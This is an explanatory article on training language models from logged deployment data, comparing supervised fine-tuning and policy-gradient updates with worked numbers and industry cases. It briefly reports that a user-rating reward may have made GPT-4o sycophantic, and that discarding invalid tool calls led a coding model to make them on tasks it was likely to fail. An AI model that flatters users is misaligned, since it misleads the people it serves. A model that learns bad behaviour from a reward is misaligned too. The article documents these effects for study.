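# Supervised and policy-gradient training on logged AI deployment data

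## What a deployment log records and how it becomes training data

AI developers keep records of how people use their systems, and many train the next version of a system on those records. These systems are mostly language models, programs that answer a request by sampling text from a probability distribution. A deployment log is a collection of records that each contain a user's request, the model's answer and, when available, some sign of how the user reacted. Two families of methods train the model on a log. Supervised fine-tuning uses logged answers as examples to copy, raising the probability that the model gives them. Policy-gradient training, which comes from reinforcement learning, shifts the probability of each answer by an amount that depends on a score.

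In both cases the data come partly from the model. It produced the answers, and those answers may have affected what users asked next or whether they came back. A classifier trained on a fixed archive of photographs doesn't influence its data this way, because its guess about one photograph has no effect on the next. Anyone choosing or judging an update therefore has to ask how much of the model's influence on its own data is included in the gradient, the direction in which training moves the model's parameters.

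### One training round

A training round is one cycle of deploying a model, logging its use, training on the log and deploying the result. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a fast round at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Cursor serves the current version of its coding model, Composer, to real users, and software in the editor converts their behaviour into signals. The company turns billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and runs a set of tests to check that the model hasn't become worse. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

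Other rounds are slower and simpler. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulates a small language model that attempts 30 tasks a day. A judge, which can be the model itself or a separate reader of the user's reactions, picks the attempts worth learning from. Training runs overnight, mostly as supervised fine-tuning on those attempts, and the next day starts with the updated model. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulations, some covering a simulated year, whereas most work on learning from feedback measures one round or a few.

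Large chat services also train on their logs. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later judged that this change, combined with others, may have helped make the model sycophantic, meaning prone to flattering users and agreeing with them. People can also review logs before they are used in training. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked internal documents that people read real ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models.

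### The fields of a record

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft service that makes repeated choices, such as which news article to put at the top of a page, and learns from the clicks. The service records four values for each interaction: the context, the action, the reward, and the probability with which it chose that action. In a language model's log, the context is the request, x, and the action is the output, y. The reward, r, is a number that the developer assigns to the output based on the user's reaction.

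Of the four, the probability is the easiest to leave out, since nothing in the product depends on it. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) lists it as an optional log field. A developer who trains on somebody else's log usually won't have it, because public collections of real conversations come from various models, many of them closed-source (Wang, Su and colleagues, *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, 2026). Even a developer who controls the whole system can lose it. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (Guan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies set-ups in which one program serves the model and another trains it. The two programs compute different probabilities for the same text from the same version of the model because they differ in numerical precision and implementation. By the time a record reaches the trainer, the version that produced it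 may be gone, and a long task can span several versions. The developer can recover the exact probability, for instance by keeping snapshots of old versions and reloading them, but this takes memory and time.

If the log doesn't include the probabilities of the system's choices, they can be estimated. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (2010) fits a regression to the log to estimate how often the old system would have chosen each action in each context, and sets a minimum value so that no estimate is too close to zero. The method can also work for a system that never randomised. If the system always showed one advertisement on Monday and another on Tuesday, the log looks as though it had chosen between them at random with equal probability, provided that the two days brought equal numbers of visitors of the same kind. This is a strong assumption for a chat model, because its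 answers on Monday may change what people ask on Tuesday.

A recorded probability is useless if it belongs to an output the user didn't see. Editors at MSN, one of the sites where Agarwal and colleagues deployed their service, sometimes overrode the system's choice by locking a story in place, and typical logging systems record only the override.

Explicit feedback is rarer still. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot receive a heart emoji, the reaction chosen for training. Developers therefore look for users' opinions elsewhere in the log. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) stores the conversation so far, the response and the user's next message, on the grounds that a follow-up often shows that the response was wrong or missed the instruction. For coding and writing assistants,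 *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) uses users' edits to the model's draft.

Users often don't react at all, and the same log could produce quite different rewards depending on how researchers interpret that silence. Han and colleagues label every message without a heart as a 0, raise the share of hearts to 10% of their training examples, and train a second model to predict the chance of a heart, which they use as the reward. Wang, Su and colleagues discard sessions in which the user wrote nothing further. In Kongsilp's most careful design, unclear reactions contribute nothing to the model's training.

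Dropping records can also teach a model bad behavior. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Because these calls never received a negative reward, training encouraged Composer to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

Reactions can mislead even when they are plentiful. In one of Kongsilp's experiments, simulated customers could see their conversation with a service agent but not whether the agent had done the job. The component that interpreted their reactions did so correctly, but 80% of the attempts it passed on for training were failures for which the customer had said thank you. The timing of reactions matters too. Agarwal and colleagues found that clickbait gets its clicks quickly, so it looks better at first than it is. Their service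 therefore waits the same length of time for every record before releasing it to the learner.

### Policies, and whose outputs are in the log

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy π, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible output y for each request x. The logging policy μ is the model version that produced the outputs in the log. The missing field discussed in the previous paragraphs is therefore μ(y|x). It should be the probability under the distribution the service actually sampled from, including the effect of any settings that make sampling more or less random.

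Training is on-policy when π and μ are the same model and off-policy when the outputs come from another model or an older version. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes some mismatch as inevitable in practical systems for language models. The distinction is partly a matter of degree, because after one training step on a log, the model already differs slightly from the one that produced the log. Cursor's cycle is only five hours because Jackson and colleagues want data that are fully or almost fully on-policy. They expect staler data to make training harder and to increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

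### The score function

One quantity turns up in every update that follows. The score function is the gradient of the log-probability of an output with respect to the model's parameters, ∇log π(y|x). It is the direction in which to move the parameters so as to make that output more likely. Averaged over the model's own outputs it is zero, and the proof takes two lines:

Σ_y π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = Σ_y ∇π(y|x), because ∇log π = ∇π / π;

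Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0, because the probabilities always sum to one.

The cancellation is easiest to see in a model that can answer only in style A or style B. Its single parameter is p, the probability of B, which is currently 0.2. The score of a B answer is 1/p = 5, and that of an A answer is −1/(1 − p) = −1.25. B answers are a fifth of the total, so the average score is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1.25 = 0. Pulling the model towards every output in proportion to how often it already produces it therefore leaves p unchanged on average. For the average gradient to be nonzero, something such as a reward must weight some outputs differently from others. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the same identity allows a baseline to be subtracted from the reward without changing the average gradient.

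The average score is guaranteed to be zero only if the outputs come from the current model. If training has moved p to 0.3 but B still makes up a fifth of the log's records, the average score is 0.2/0.3 − 0.8/0.7, or about −0.48, which pulls p back down towards the old model even before any reward is applied.

### Two meanings of "likelihood ratio"

Readers who check these formulas against the literature will find conflicting uses of "likelihood ratio". *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2001) uses the term for the score function, since ∇π/π is a ratio with a likelihood in the denominator, and traces the method behind it to the 1960s. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, a survey by Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), also lists "likelihood ratio method" as a name for the gradient estimator built on the score.

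In much recent work, "likelihood ratio" means the importance weight, π(y|x)/μ(y|x), which is the current model's probability of a logged output divided by the logging policy's. It corrects for outputs that came from an older model. *Variance Reduction based Partial Trajectory Reuse to Accelerate Policy Gradient Optimization* (2022) treats the two terms as synonyms, and *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) calls the ratio of current to old policy the likelihood ratio. A paper's date is only a rough guide to which meaning it uses, since *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) still uses "likelihood-ratio identity" in the older sense. The numerator is a safer guide, because it is a gradient in the score function and a plain probability in the importance weight.

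The importance weight and the score are easy to confuse because the score is a limit calculated from the weight. Mohamed and colleagues derive the score by comparing a model with a slightly changed copy of itself. In the two-style case, raising p, the probability of a B answer, from 0.20 to 0.21 gives a B answer an importance weight of 0.21/0.20 = 1.05. Subtracting 1 and dividing by the change of 0.01 gives 5, the score of B. An A answer has a weight of 0.79/0.80 = 0.9875, so its score is −1.25. *From Importance Sampling to Doubly Robust Policy Gradient* (2019) derives families of policy-gradient methods this way.

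### A running example

We can compare updates on the same log by giving the two-style model some hypothetical users. The numbers are invented and easy to check by hand. In each round, every user sends one request, which is either easy or hard. For both kinds of request, the model answers in style B with probability p = 0.2 and otherwise in style A. Users approve 90% of style A answers to easy requests and 40% of style A answers to hard ones. Both rates are 10 percentage points lower for style B. An approved answer has reward 1, and any other answer has reward 0.

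The answer's style also affects the user's next request, which is easy with probability 50% after an A answer and 90% after a B answer. B answers might, for example, take longer to read but leave the user with simpler follow-up questions. Across all users, the share of easy requests settles at 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%. At that share, users approve 0.58 × 90% + 0.42 × 40% = 69% of A answers and 59% of B answers.

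| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval on easy requests | 90% | 80% |
| Approval on hard requests | 40% | 30% |
| Chance that the user's next request is easy | 50% | 90% |
| Approval in the settled state | 69% | 59% |
| Records in a log of 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Approved records | 552 | 118 |

The log therefore holds 670 approvals in 1,000 records, or 67%. These are expected counts, and a real log would vary around them. Style A appears better by ten points on both easy and hard requests.

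A four-field log leaves out the third row of the table. Each record has a request, an output, a probability and a reward, but no field connects a user's request in this round with the answer that the same user got in the last one. The developer could make that connection by keeping and using a user identifier and a time stamp. Much of the theory of learning from logs does not use it. Agarwal and colleagues work with contextual bandits, learning problems in which each request is scored alone and requests are assumed not to depend on earlier outputs. They mention drift, such as breaking news that changes what MSN's readers want, but that drift comes from outside the system. Here the 58% comes from the model, because the share of easy requests is 0.5 + 0.4p, so an update that changes p also changes the requests in the next log.

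For any update a developer might run on these 1,000 records, we need to ask whether it accounts for which outputs the model produced (four A answers for every B, because p was 0.2) and whether it accounts for how those outputs affect later requests.

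## Cross-entropy fine-tuning on logged outputs

Supervised fine-tuning is the simpler way to train on a deployment log, but the result depends heavily on which output the developer picks as the target for each request. With the two-style model's log, one choice of target leaves the share of B answers at 20%, another lowers it to 17.6%, and a small change to the loss removes B answers altogether.

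### The loss and its gradient

The cross-entropy loss for a request x and a target y is −log π(y|x). Because a language model writes one token at a time, the loss is a sum over the tokens of the target:

L = −Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}).

At each position, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He et al., 2026) gives the gradient with respect to the logits as the predicted probabilities minus the target, which is 1 for the token in the data and 0 for every other token. A training step goes against the gradient, so it raises the target token's logit in proportion to 0.1 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, and in proportion to 0.99 if the probability was 0.01. The least likely target tokens therefore get the largest increases, though an unlikely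 token may be either useful new information or a mistake in the data.

If we treat an answer's style as a single token, the two-style model has one logit, log(p/(1 − p)). A B record pushes it up by 1 − p = 0.8, and an A record pushes it down by p = 0.2. These are the earlier scores of 5 and −1.25 multiplied by p(1 − p) = 0.16, because we now take the derivative with respect to the logit instead of p.

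The cross-entropy loss does not depend on who wrote the target text, so an expert's answer, a user's correction and the model's own earlier output all produce the same gradient if the text is the same. The loss also does not depend on the logging policy's probability or the user's reaction unless the developer uses them to filter or weight the examples.

The text before each target token also comes from the log. In a long conversation, the model learns to continue exchanges that an older version helped create, which may differ from those the current model would help create. Some of the methods below reweight tokens as though the current model had sampled them, but Li, He and colleagues note that this doesn't make the preceding text on-policy.

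### Copying every output, or only the approved ones

If the developer uses all 1,000 records as targets, p stays at 0.2. The average score is zero, so the upward push from the B records (200 × 0.8) cancels the downward push from the A records (800 × 0.2).

That zero is an average over possible logs. A real log might hold 190 or 210 B records by chance, and a model trained to convergence would reproduce that deviation. The result also holds only if the service samples from the same distribution that the trainer differentiates. Many services sample conservatively, so unlikely answers appear less often than the model's raw probabilities imply. Training on such a log would make the model even more conservative, though no user asked for that.

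Filtered fine-tuning keeps only the outputs that users approved. Kongsilp's simulated models mostly learned this way overnight. In the running example, the developer keeps 118 B records and 552 A records. The total push is 118 × 0.8 − 552 × 0.2 = −16, which averages −0.016 over all 1,000 records.

The first policy-gradient step is the same. With rewards of 1 and 0, it follows the slope of the expected approval rate. On the logged mix of requests, that rate is 0.59p + 0.69(1 − p), so its slope in p is −0.10. Multiplying by 0.16 to convert to the logit gives −0.016 again.

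Discarding the failures loses no information about the average direction here. The 330 unapproved records contain 82 B answers and 248 A answers, so their total push is 82 × 0.8 − 248 × 0.2 = +16, the exact opposite of the approved records' total. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the policy gradient for 0/1 rewards into a part from successes and a part from failures. As long as the outputs come from the current model, the two parts must cancel on average, so either one is enough to determine the average direction.

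This is no longer true once p has changed. Filtered fine-tuning on the fixed log has a gradient of 0.118 − 0.67p per record, while the policy gradient is −0.10 × p(1 − p). At p = 0.18, these are about −0.003 and −0.015. Filtered fine-tuning stops changing p when its gradient reaches zero, at 118/670 = 17.6% B answers. The policy gradient keeps lowering p until the model gives no B answers.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes filtered fine-tuning as minimising the cross-entropy between the model and the logging policy's outputs reweighted by reward. B answers make up 17.6% of the approved outputs, so the fine-tuned model settles at 17.6% B answers. It reproduces the mix of outputs users liked, whereas a policy gradient shifts the model towards whatever they liked most often.

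This keeps the model close to the logging policy and limits how much it can improve before the developer collects a new log. It also makes training safer, because if failures had negative weights, the loss could keep falling without limit as the probability of a failed output approached zero, and the model could break down. A developer might also prefer to change the model less in each round when approvals are unreliable. In Kongsilp's experiment with polite customers, for example, most of the approved attempts were failures.

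### Weighting targets by reward

The developer can also multiply each record's loss by its reward instead of dropping records. This is the same as filtered fine-tuning when rewards are 1 or 0, while graded rewards give more influence to the outputs that users liked better. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, tried a version that samples examples in proportion to a quality score. On a simulated walking task with data of mixed quality, it scored 66.2, compared with 58.8 for plain filtered fine-tuning.

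Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the expected policy gradient, but it does change where cross-entropy training settles. Suppose the developer adds 1 to every reward, so that approved answers have a weight of 2 and all others a weight of 1. The first step of cross-entropy training is still −0.016, but B records now carry a total weight of 318 out of 1,670, so training settles at 19.0% B instead of 17.6%. The added constant trains the model to imitate every logged answer, approved or not, which keeps it near its old behaviour. Using star ratings from 1 to 5 directly as weights causes the same problem, since the model learns to imitate even the one-star answers.

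### Filtered fine-tuning as a lower bound on reward

Qin and Springenberg explain why filtered fine-tuning starts out like a policy gradient and then stops short. They begin with J, the average reward of the model's own outputs. The developer can estimate J from the log by multiplying each reward by the importance weight π/μ. For any positive number z, z ≥ 1 + log z. Putting π/μ in place of z gives

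J ≥ average over the log of r log π(y|x) + a constant.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the average on the right is the filtered fine-tuning objective up to a constant factor. Training therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward J. The argument assumes that rewards aren't negative and that the logging policy gives some probability to every output the current model might produce. The bound equals J when π and μ are equal, so training should start from the model that produced the data. A recent deployment log fits these conditions better than expert text does.

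In the running example, J is the approval rate on the logged mix of requests. At p = 20%, J and the floor are both 67%. As p falls, the floor peaks at 67.1% when p = 17.6%, where J is 67.2%. By p = 5%, J has risen to 68.5% but the floor has dropped to 60.1%, so raising the floor is a poor way to raise the reward over this range.

Qin and Springenberg illustrate the shortfall with a choice between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right lever always does. If the data come from a player who chooses at random, the successes contain twice as many right pulls as left pulls. A model trained on these successes pulls right two thirds of the time and gets an average reward of 5/6, while always pulling right would give 1.

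The proposed remedy, importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning (iw-SFT), multiplies the loss on each approved output by q/μ, where q is a distribution that the developer chooses. If q follows the current model during training, the floor rises to meet J, and the lever-puller learns to pull right every time. On the two-style log, setting q equal to the current model recovers the policy gradient, −0.10 × p(1 − p), without the failed records. The logged probabilities supply the missing information. A developer who knows that B was 20% of 1,000 outputs and that users approved 118 of the B outputs can calculate that B's approval rate was 59%. In practice the developer has to limit how large the weights become, so q follows the current model only loosely.

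In their main experiment, Qin and Springenberg trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, on 1,000 worked solutions written by Google's Gemini. The model scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, when trained with their method and 56.7% with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The exam has only 30 questions, so the difference is three questions. They also didn't have Gemini's probabilities and used those of the Qwen model before fine-tuning instead, which weakens the link between the experiment and the theory. A developer whose logs record μ(y|x) would not need this substitute.

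### Fine-tuning as a flawed policy gradient

Other papers rewrite the gradient itself. *GFT* (2026) does so in three steps. It writes the fine-tuning gradient as an average over the training data, then as an average over the model's own outputs, with each output weighted by its probability in the data divided by its probability under the model. Finally, it assumes that the data contain exactly one answer, y*, for each request. The direction of training is then

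−∇L = E_{y∼π} [ (1[y = y*] / π(y|x)) ∇log π(y|x) ],

where 1[y = y*] is 1 if the output matches the expert's answer exactly and 0 otherwise. This has the form of an on-policy policy gradient with a very sparse reward and a weight of 1/π.

In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) derive the same identity and attribute fine-tuned models' poor performance outside their training data to the weight 1/π, which is very large when the model gives the expert's answer a low probability. The identity shouldn't be taken too literally, because fine-tuning doesn't sample from the model, and the large weight exactly offsets how rarely the model would produce that answer. Wu and colleagues call the identity a theoretical lens. Real training does still push strongly on unlikely tokens.

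The assumption of a single expert answer doesn't hold for a log of the model's own outputs. If the records are unfiltered, the data distribution is μ, and the weight μ/π is 1 for every output when training begins. If only approved records are used, the initial weight is the output's approval rate divided by the overall rate of 67%. This gives 0.88 for B and 1.03 for A, neither of which is extreme. The diagnosis applies better to old logs, logs from another model, and user-written corrections, all of which can contain text that the current model would rarely produce.

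Wu and colleagues' remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss on each token by the model's current probability for it and treats this factor as a constant when computing the gradient. This cancels the 1/π in the gradient, so training maximises the probability of each target token instead of its logarithm. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 maths problems with solutions. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 15.92 to 18.01 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 31.58 with DFT.

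One experiment in the DFT paper uses data closer to a deployment log. The base model answered 100,000 questions four times each, and an automatic checker kept about 140,000 correct answers. Training on these answers brought the average score to 23.97 with filtered fine-tuning and 35.43 with DFT. GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples new answers throughout training, reached 32.00.

Developers should be careful about using DFT on user approvals, because it favors outputs that are already common. A common output has more records in the log, and DFT also weights each record by the output's probability, so that probability counts twice. On the approved records in the two-style log, the first step is 0.118 × 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.552 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.069, more than four times the policy gradient. Even on the unfiltered log, where ordinary fine-tuning does nothing, DFT's first step is −0.096, and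 it eventually eliminates B. If we swap the approval rates so that users prefer B, the log has 138 approved B answers and 472 approved A answers. Filtered fine-tuning then raises B's share to 22.6%, but DFT still lowers it.

The effect would be weaker in long answers, where many tokens have only one sensible choice and a probability near 1. The maths results may even benefit from it, if a model's most frequent answer tends to be correct. There is less reason to expect the most frequent answer to be the one users prefer. Wu and colleagues found a similar limit with factual questions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%, which they attribute to DFT reinforcing answers the model was already likely to give.

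### Proximal and anchored variants

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) shows that DFT corresponds to a particular choice of q in the lower-bound framework and gives a tighter bound than ordinary fine-tuning, again assuming a reward only for reproducing the reference answer. But the paper also finds a feedback loop in which targets to which the model already assigns high probability get more weight, so training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data.

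The ASFT method adds a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution has moved from that of the base model. After training on 10,000 medical questions, LLaMA-2-7B averaged 42.03 on three medical tests with ASFT, 33.37 with ordinary fine-tuning and 29.19 with DFT, compared with 31.38 before training. In mathematics, ASFT was ahead of DFT with 10,000 and 100,000 examples but slightly behind with 30,000. On a deployment log, a developer could measure the divergence from the deployed model. The penalty would then limit how far DFT moves the model towards common outputs, but DFT would still move it in that direction.

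*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) treats fine-tuning as a policy gradient in which every token in the data has an advantage of 1, where the advantage is how much better an action is than the average one. This assumes that all the data are correct. The paper's method, PSFT, uses clipping, a technique from reinforcement learning. A token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 28% relative to a recent copy of the model.

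Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, PSFT mainly helps the model keep abilities it already had. After training on long maths solutions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 46.98 on maths tests with PSFT and 47.99 with ordinary fine-tuning. On other subjects, it averaged 61.26 with PSFT and 57.90 with ordinary fine-tuning. The largest difference was in following instructions, where ordinary fine-tuning cut the score from 73.94 to 54.42 and PSFT lowered it only to 73.03. Adding a warm-up phase of ordinary fine-tuning before PSFT improved the maths score but reduced the instruction-following score to 55.07.

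Zhu, Xie and colleagues say that PSFT isn't a policy-gradient method because its data are fixed and its advantages are all 1. But the difference nearly disappears on a company's own log if the comparison copy is the logging policy and the developer keeps only approved outputs. The PSFT objective is then the average of π/μ times a 0/1 reward, with clipping. That average is the importance-weighted estimate of J that Qin and Springenberg started from.

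Li, He and colleagues raise a more general objection to reweighting. DFT and similar methods give each token in the data a weight of zero or more, so they can weaken or strengthen the token's effect on training but can't reverse it. Their own method starts with ordinary fine-tuning, freezes the resulting change to the model, and then learns where to reduce, reverse or amplify that change to make the model's predictions more certain. It scored 1.9 to 6.1 points higher than DFT in mathematics across three models. But certainty is a questionable guide for a deployed chatbot, because the chatbot can be confident about an answer that users dislike, and this stage of training doesn't use their reactions.

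The table compares the updates on the same 1,000 records, starting from p = 0.2. The last column is for training that continues until p stops changing, with the logged mix of requests held fixed.

| Update | First step in the logit of p, per record | Final share of B |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on all records | 0 | 20% |
| Cross-entropy on approved records | −0.016 | 17.6% |
| Cross-entropy with weights of 2 and 1 | −0.016 | 19.0% |
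| Policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0 | −0.016 | 0% |
| iw-SFT, with q equal to the current model | −0.016 | 0% |
| DFT on approved records | −0.069 | 0% |
| DFT on all records | −0.096 | 0% |

### Training on users' corrections

A filter can only choose among outputs that the model already produces, but users' corrections can supply better ones. *Echo* (Dong, Liang et al., 2026) describes a system at Tencent that trains a code-completion model on the code that programmers finally keep. When the model receives a request, the system records the code before and after the cursor. It waits until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, then takes the code now between those two parts as the target. A second language model shortens this code to a reasonable length for a suggestion, and a verifier removes faulty or unsafe examples. The system then trains the model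 on the resulting examples with ordinary cross-entropy, using 50,000 examples in the main experiment.

Over five months, as the team improved this pipeline, the share of suggestions accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% among Tencent's programmers and from 25.01% to 37.55% among external users. The model's share of all code inside the company grew less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. Part of the rise in acceptance could come from better timing. The training data include empty targets that teach the model when to make no suggestion, and withholding doubtful suggestions means fewer are rejected.

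Programmers write only part of Echo's target code. If a programmer accepts a suggestion unchanged, the final code is the model's own output, and the loss treats it like code that the programmer typed. Dong and colleagues also worry that the final code may be a quick hack instead of a good solution. They reduce the number of examples to which the model assigns very low probability, on the grounds that these often come from unusual behaviour such as pasting a large block. Like DFT, this guards against noise at the risk of discarding the examples most useful for training.

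Chat users seldom write out the answer they wanted, so developers have to construct a target from their complaints. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, examined a million ChatGPT conversations and classified 26.51% of user messages as further attempts at the same request with some feedback. They had a model rewrite its earlier answer using that feedback. A developer can use the rewrite as a cross-entropy target, but Jin and colleagues got better results by training on both versions to raise the probability of the rewrite relative to the original. Filtering the rewrites for quality mattered even more. On their test of user satisfaction, judged by another language model, the gain was 23.4 points with filtering and 2.5 without it.

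To avoid training on ChatGPT's outputs in this experiment, Jin and colleagues replaced its answers with new ones from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but kept the users' messages. A complaint about ChatGPT's answer could therefore follow a new answer that didn't have the same fault. A company that trains on its own log doesn't have this problem.

A model asked to rewrite an answer to correct one fact may also change the tone and layout, and a model trained on the rewrite with cross-entropy will learn all of these changes. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, avoid full rewrites for this reason. Their system, SLIFT, breaks each follow-up message into parts. A part can be a requirement that any good answer to the original request had to meet, an optional preference, or something that gives no reliable evidence about the earlier answer.

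For the requirements, SLIFT runs the original model over the logged answer twice, once with the user's correction in the context and once without it. It then trains an adapter, a small set of added parameters, to match the predictions made with the correction, and penalizes it for deviating from those made without it. The logged answer supplies the context at each position but is no longer the training target. A separate adapter handles optional preferences, so that one user's request for a kitchen analogy doesn't become the default for everyone.

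These methods use the user's next message only as evidence about the previous answer, although an answer's effect on later requests would also first appear there. SLIFT classes a separate new request as a part of the message with nothing to learn from, and Jin and colleagues don't build rewrites from new requests, which make up 40.40% of the messages in their data. In the running example, the benefit of a B answer is that the user's next request is more likely to be easy. A developer who sorted follow-ups as these methods do would set those requests aside as new topics, and B would get no credit for them.

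## Policy gradients on fresh logs

Filtered fine-tuning imitates the outputs that users approved, while a policy-gradient update moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Nobody has a formula for how a user's reaction depends on the text, so the developer can't differentiate the reaction. The policy gradient still works because the only derivative it needs is that of the model's own probabilities.

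### Deriving the gradient for one request

Take a single request x, and let r(x, y) be the average reward that output y earns from users. The model's expected reward on that request is

J = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y).

Only π depends on the parameters, so the gradient is

∇J = Σ_y r(x, y) ∇π(y|x).

This sum runs over every possible output, while a log contains only the outputs that the model happened to produce. Replacing ∇π with π ∇log π solves the problem:

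∇J = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x).

Each term now includes the probability π(y|x), so the sum is the average of the reward times the score function over the model's own outputs. The developer estimates this average by multiplying each record's reward by the score function at its output and averaging over the log.

The derivation assumes that the parameters affect the reward only through the choice of output. Baxter and Bartlett note that if the parameters also affect the reward for a given output, the average needs another term, the gradient of the reward itself. This would happen if the model being trained also scored its own outputs, since each update would then change the scoring.

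In the two-style model, the logit scores of 0.8 for B and −0.2 for A, with approval rates of 59% and 69%, give a gradient of

0.2 × 0.59 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.69 × 0.2 = −0.016.

The update therefore makes B answers rarer, by the same first step as filtered fine-tuning.

### How the gradient accounts for the model's choice of outputs

We can check this result by counting. If p rises from 0.20 to 0.21, the model gives 210 B answers and 790 A answers to the next 1,000 requests of the same kind. Users would approve 210 × 0.59 + 790 × 0.69 = 669 of them, one fewer than before. This loss matches the slope of −0.10 with respect to p. The policy gradient accounts for which outputs the model produced in the sense that it includes how a parameter change affects the average reward by changing how often each output occurs.

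The training code usually computes the negative average of r log π(y|x) as the loss and treats the logged outputs as fixed data, so it is easy to miss that the gradient accounts for changes in the sampling probabilities. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) points out that the gradient passes only through the log-probability and not through the sampling of outputs. The derivation has already turned the change in sampling probabilities into the score function, so also differentiating through the sampling would add a term that doesn't belong in the gradient of the expected reward.

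Only the gradient of this loss is useful, and only while the outputs come from the current model. The loss value doesn't measure performance. On the two-style log it is about 0.31, which is neither the approval rate nor the disapproval rate.

A single reward multiplies the score of every token in a long answer. Training on an approved answer that contains one wrong sentence therefore makes that sentence more likely too. Separating the bad sentence from the good ones takes many records, including some in which the mistake led to disapproval.

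### Baselines and negative rewards

With rewards of 1 and 0, no record directly lowers the probability of its own output. B's probability falls only because the approved A records have a larger effect on the update.

A baseline is a number the developer subtracts from every reward. REINFORCE, the policy-gradient method that Williams published in 1992, includes one. As Lambert explains, each parameter update is the product of the learning rate, the score, and the difference between the reward and the baseline. Outputs with rewards below the baseline get a negative weight, which lowers their probability directly. The overall approval rate of 67% is a natural baseline for the two-style log.

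| Records | Number | Push on the logit per record, no baseline | Push per record, baseline of 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, approved | 118 | +0.800 | +0.264 |
| B, not approved | 82 | 0 | −0.536 |
| A, approved | 552 | −0.200 | −0.066 |
| A, not approved | 248 | 0 | +0.134 |
| Total for the log | 1,000 | −16 | −16 |

The total is the same because the average score is zero, but now the B records push B down by themselves. The estimate is also less noisy. In real logs of 1,000 independent records, the gradient would have the wrong sign about 5% of the time without a baseline and about 0.5% of the time with one.

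The baseline can depend on the request but not on the output. Hard requests get fewer approvals whatever the model answers, so a lower baseline for them keeps the update from penalizing an answer just because its request was hard. Some methods get a baseline for each request by sampling several answers to it. REINFORCE Leave One Out, for example, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others, which keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. GRPO also compares rewards within a group of answers to the same request. A deployment log usually has only one answer to each request, so a developer needs a less specific baseline, such as the average reward in the batch.

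Negative weights are less dangerous on fresh logs than on a fixed log. As an output gets rarer, it appears in fewer new records, so the total push against it shrinks. But the model also stops learning about it. At p = 0.01, a log of 1,000 records contains about ten B answers, too few to show whether users have started to like them.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor used this method to train Tab, the autocomplete model in its code editor. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, Tab runs over 400 million times a day, whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing.

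A developer could leave that decision to a separate filter. In 2022, GitHub Copilot used a simple statistical model with 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. The filter blocked any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted to use what Tab had already learned about code, so it trained Tab itself to make suggestions selectively.

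In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability q, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75q − 0.25(1 − q) = q − 0.25.

Showing the suggestion is therefore better than silence exactly when q is above 25%. Training rewards the model for following this rule, though the model never has to output q.

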